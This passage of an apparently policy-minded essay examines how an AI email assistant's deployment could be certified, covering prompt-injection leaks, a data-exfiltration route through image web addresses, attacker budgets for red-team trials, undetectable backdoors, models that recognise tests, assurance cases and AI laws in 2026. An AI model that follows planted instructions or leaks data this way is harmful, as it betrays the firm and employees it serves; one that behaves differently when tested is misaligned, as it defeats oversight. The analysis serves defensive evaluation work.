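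This approach could place too little responsibility on developers. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems. Those firms often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. A certificate would therefore need evidence from both the developer, which can document the weights and training, and the deploying firm, which can document the permissions and filters.

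### The email assistant with two sets of permissions

In its first deployment, the email assistant reads an employee's mail and saves draft replies in a folder, and the employee decides whether to send them. A year later, the firm lets the same model open attachments and send replies itself.

The new permission increases the risk even though the weights have not changed. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, processes text from strangers and can send information out. The drafting assistant cannot send anything, but with the new permission it meets all three conditions, so a single hostile message could make it leak a contract. Attachments also give an attacker new places to hide instructions, such as a spreadsheet cell or a scanned page.

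| Claim | Draft only | Send and open attachments |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is running the certified weights, instructions and permissions | Proved, by comparing digital fingerprints of the files | Proved in the same way |
| Nothing leaves the firm until an employee presses "send" | Proved, from the code of the mail software | No longer true |
| No message marked confidential goes to an outside address | Proved, if a filter checks all outgoing mail | Proved in the same way |
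| Ordinary replies rarely reveal confidential facts in unmarked messages | Bounded, by testing the assistant and employees together | Bounded, but only after new tests of the assistant alone |
| An attacker with stated resources cannot make the assistant leak a contract | Argued, with a bound for attackers like the testers | Argued, and the old attack tests no longer apply |
| A malicious attachment cannot run code elsewhere on the firm's network | Not needed | Proved, if the program that opens attachments is isolated by code simple enough to verify |

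The proof in the second row has to cover every route by which information could leave the firm, including ones that don't look like sending. Suppose the mail program automatically loads the images in a draft. The assistant could write a confidential price into an image's web address, and loading the image would deliver the price to whoever runs the server at that address before the employee had read the draft.

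To measure how well employees check drafts, testers could slip 600 drafts that reveal a confidential figure into their folders. If employees send 12 of them, the testers can say with 95% confidence that employees miss at most 3.2% of such drafts. If the assistant writes one such draft in every 1,000, then at that miss rate about one message in 31,000 leaks something. Once the assistant sends mail without employees checking it, the rate rises to one in 1,000. The 3.2% limit might also stop holding, because employees may check less carefully as they come to trust the assistant.

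### A testable claim and an attacker budget

The claim that an assistant is "resistant to hostile instructions" is too vague to certify, because nobody could show it was false. A testable claim is that no outside attacker within a stated budget can make the assistant send the contents of a confidential message to an outside address. Testers can plant a unique string in each confidential message and search outgoing mail for it. This search detects copied text but not paraphrases, so the firm would still have to argue that the test captures the leaks the firm cares about.

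The threat model's attacker budget limits how much effort the claim covers. It might allow two experts, one month, 10,000 messages, full knowledge of the assistant's instructions and a private copy of the model to practise on. Common Criteria evaluators score the effort behind each attack they find, whereas this budget would be set in advance.

To support such a claim, testers could treat a whole attack as one trial. A random sample of hostile messages would not support it, because a real attacker learns from each refusal. If 60 independent teams each spend the full budget and all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of similar teams that would succeed. This bound is statistically valid but weak. If 5% of teams can succeed and 100 teams attack the firm, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. At £20,000 a team, the test costs £1.2 million, and lowering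 the limit to 1% would take 300 teams and £6 million. Teams that share methods are not independent, so these figures are optimistic.

Automated attackers can make the trials cheaper, but real attackers can use them too. A budget of one month of computing time allows a stronger attack each time AI improves, so earlier test results would understate the danger.

Researchers have tailored attacks to individual published defences against hostile instructions, and have broken most of the defences they tested. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate the risk of such attacks, and advised them to limit the damage a successful one can do. A certifier should therefore give more weight to restrictions on the assistant's actions than to its record of refusing hostile messages.

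### Independent testers and hidden tests

Testers need access to the exact deployment, including its filters, and to a version with the filters switched off, so that they can find out how much each layer contributes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without early access for AISI showed that this arrangement can fail. A certifier could make access a condition of the certificate.

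The developer should not see the tests in advance, because training on similar scenarios can improve a test result without improving behaviour elsewhere, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the tests secret is hard if they run on the developer's servers. The tester could run the model in a secure facility instead. Alternatively, the developer could agree not to record or read the test traffic, but secrecy would then depend partly on trust.

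Repeated attempts at certification also weaken a hidden test. Suppose the testers require n messages without a failure and report only "pass" or "fail". They let the developer submit up to k versions of the model. If every version fails at a rate of at least p, the chance that one of them passes by luck is at most

k × e^(−np)

Suppose a developer can submit a model up to k times, and each submission must pass n new trials without a failure. The chance that a model with failure rate p passes at least once is at most ke^(−np). Setting this bound to 5% gives np = ln(20k). With one submission, np is about 3, which is the rule of three. With 20 submissions it is about 6, so the testers need twice as many clean trials for the same claim, which is a modest increase. But if the testers also give the developer the messages that caused each failure, the developer can train on them, and a later pass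 on the same messages is very weak evidence of security.

A hidden test can support a statistical bound for ordinary mail. The certifier can only argue that the testers are competent and have no stake in the result.

### Evidence about training

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour from every efficient test, so a certifier needs evidence about the training as well as test results. Training records also matter when the developer is honest. For example, Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 whose training left out exercises in accepting failure, and a certifier who knew this could have looked for the consequences.

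A certifier could check a training record by repeating parts of it. Suppose the developer saves the weights at 1,000 points during training, along with the data used between each point and the next. The certifier repeats 300 randomly chosen stretches and compares the results with the saved weights. If the developer falsified ten stretches, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. But this would take about 30% of the computing used in the original training, and small differences between chips would make exact comparison difficult.

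Even a perfect match would show only that these data produced these weights. The data could still be harmful, since training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. The developer can only argue, using interpretability and experiments on similar models, that training did not leave the assistant with a dangerous disposition.

### Incident reports and suspension

The assumptions behind a certificate may turn out to be wrong, and the certifier will often learn this from an incident. So the firm would have to report every leak, and every near miss that a filter caught, within a fixed time.

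The certifier can test the firm's reporting by staging leaks without warning. If it stages 100 and the firm reports all of them on time, the firm probably misses at most 3% of similar leaks. This bound does not cover kinds of leak that nobody thought to stage, such as a false tip to the police.

The certificate should also list the events that suspend it:

- The developer changes the weights, instructions or filters.
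- The firm gives the assistant a new tool, permission or source of data.
- Somebody publishes an attack that falls within the attacker budget.
- Monitoring finds a leak, or a shift in the firm's mail beyond a stated limit.
- An assumption turns out to be false.

Brinsa gives the example of an agent that was supposed to be contained but can reach the open internet. Its approval should then be reopened, even though its weights have not changed.

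Software can enforce the first two triggers. Before each session, a short program compares the fingerprints of the weights, instructions and permission list with those in the certificate. If anything differs, the assistant can only write drafts until the certifier has reviewed the change. A verifier could prove that this program works. But a firm that rents its model over the internet cannot inspect the weights, so it would need a signed record from the supplier's hardware or have to trust the supplier. The other triggers depend on people noticing something and being willing to report it.

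AISI has shown that suspension can work in practice. After its testing incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how it designs them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that AISI had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity. AISI set its own conditions, though, and a firm doing the same would be under more pressure to decide that it had met them, because it earns money from its assistant.

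Automatic suspension can also do harm. If the developer fixes a security hole, a strict rule would push customers to keep the faulty version. The certifier could approve some narrow changes in advance, such as adding a filter that can only block messages, and require a quick set of tests for urgent repairs to the weights.

### Assurance cases and their critics

An assurance case would join these pieces of evidence into one argument and state what each step assumes. AISI published an early template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough at cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer lists the ways the model might help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and explains why poor results on those tasks mean the risk is low.

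It has become harder to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that safeguards will prevent misuse, which is more difficult to show. Limits on permissions still allow a fairly simple argument, because an assistant with no function for sending mail cannot send any, however capable the model becomes.

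A long argument can also be much weaker than its parts. Suppose the case for the email assistant needs eight claims to be true, and the certifier is 95% confident in each. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all eight claims hold is 0.95^8, or 66%. If the certifier knows nothing about how the errors are related, the chance could be as low as 1 − 8 × 0.05, or 60%. Readers may not notice this weakness when each step looks convincing on its own.

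Critics of assurance cases in other industries worry more about bias in the people who write them. In 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who are asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could cause harm instead.

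This criticism applies strongly to AI developers, who write their cases under commercial pressure and have little operating history from which to correct them. A certifier could pay a separate team to attack the argument and publish its objections next to the case. A missing assumption would then be harder to hide than in a private judgement with no written reasons, though the argument would still not be a proof.

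### Laws and proposals in December 2026

No law yet requires a certificate of this kind. The closest is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These duties do not yet apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed categories and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The categories include recruitment and credit decisions, so an ordinary email assistant would fall outside them. If the firm repurposed the assistant to rank job applicants, it would take on the duties of a provider, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

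The Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these since 2 August 2026. They cover the model itself, so meeting them would not show whether the firm's own combination of permissions and filters was secure. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues by contrast that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes merely bought time.

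California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers of advanced models must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers disasters that could kill dozens of people or cost a billion dollars, so it would not apply to a leaked contract. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. They think California still needs more capacity for independent evaluation and better information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

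Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements, and hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI also belongs to an international network of government institutes that completed its first guidance on evaluation in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

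*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the British framework. Several closely match the requirements of a certificate: Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no statutory power to obtain models, no independent verification of safety claims, no mandatory incident reports and no power to halt a deployment. The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. That could help where a certificate cannot, because the duty would apply even in situations that nobody had listed.

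In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would vet the most advanced models before release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, he called for a "dynamic" certification process that is proportionate to the risks and can adapt quickly as the technology changes, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, goes further by proposing mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by developers and independent assessors.

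| Measure | Status | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | In most cases the provider, subject to official supervision |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force and enforceable | The developer first, then the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer, with some checks by the state |
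| AISI's best-practice work | Voluntary | Developers, with advice from AISI |
| *Guardrails for growth* | Recommendations | Government, accountable to Parliament |
| Hassabis's proposal | No legal force | A new standards body |
| Microsoft's proposal | No legal force | Government, alongside developers and independent assessors |

### Who reads the evidence

The last column of the table matters because experts can draw different conclusions from the same results. AISI and Anthropic replayed the same attack and disagreed about whether newer models were safer or merely better at recognising tests. Brinsa thinks neither reading was dishonest, and notes that the developer's reading currently decides whether a model is released. Hassabis wants certification to be proportionate to the risks "as we see it", and Brinsa asks who "we" would be.

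Hassabis modelled the new body on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a government agency oversees it. An AI equivalent could hire expensive specialists and change its tests quickly, but it would depend on money from the companies it judged. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends assessors whom developers do not fund.

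Giving the job to government creates a different problem. Under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies use classified tests to measure models' abilities in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. In response, the Federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. It accepts that this would take more time and money.

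Publishing the criteria beforehand would narrow the dispute. AISI and Anthropic could have agreed before the replay how to count runs in which a model mentioned that it might be in a test. If they had treated those runs as uninformative, they would have had to judge the newer models on the rest, or admit that too few were left. Brinsa warns that without advance criteria, "dynamic certification" could become private negotiation. No rule fixed in advance can cover every surprise, though, and runs in which a model suspected a test without saying so would still be hard to count.

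Independent assessors are also hard to find because few people have the expertise. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves do not discredit the work, but a certifier would need rules about them because assessors may hesitate to fail a possible future employer.

### False confidence and the cost of certification

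The arguments against certification are strongest for the most important claims. Buyers tend to treat a certificate as approval of the whole system, and may assume that a proof about the mail filter also covers hostile instructions. Brinsa fears that unless certificates are reviewed when their assumptions fail, people would trust old test results over current experience.

A certificate can increase total harm while making each use safer. If it halves the leaks per message but leads the firm to connect the assistant to four times as many mailboxes, total leaks double. Printing "proved", "bounded" or "argued" next to each claim would help careful buyers but not those who look only for the seal. An expiry date would at least limit how long those buyers could rely on the certificate.

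The cost of certification could also entrench the largest companies. A firm that had to repeat the £1.2 million attack test after every monthly update would spend over £14 million a year. Google and Microsoft could easily afford this, and both have leaders who favour stricter oversight. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Dublin summit that companies need to get over their allergy to regulation. Their support may be sincere, but smaller rivals would still find the expense harder to meet.

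Sharing evidence would be a better way to help small firms than exempting small developers, as SB 53 does, because a customer's contracts are no safer when a small company trained the model. If every certifier had access to the developer's tests and training records, a small firm would pay only to test its own permissions and filters. Public funding for testers would reduce the cost further.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for entrenchment. *Guardrails for growth* lists irreversible release among its ten gaps, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A rule that every release must be suspendable would therefore exclude open-weight developers. Certifying deployments instead would avoid this, because a firm can switch off its own copy. The firm also has an advantage over one that rents a model, because it can check the weights directly and no supplier can change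 them without its knowledge.
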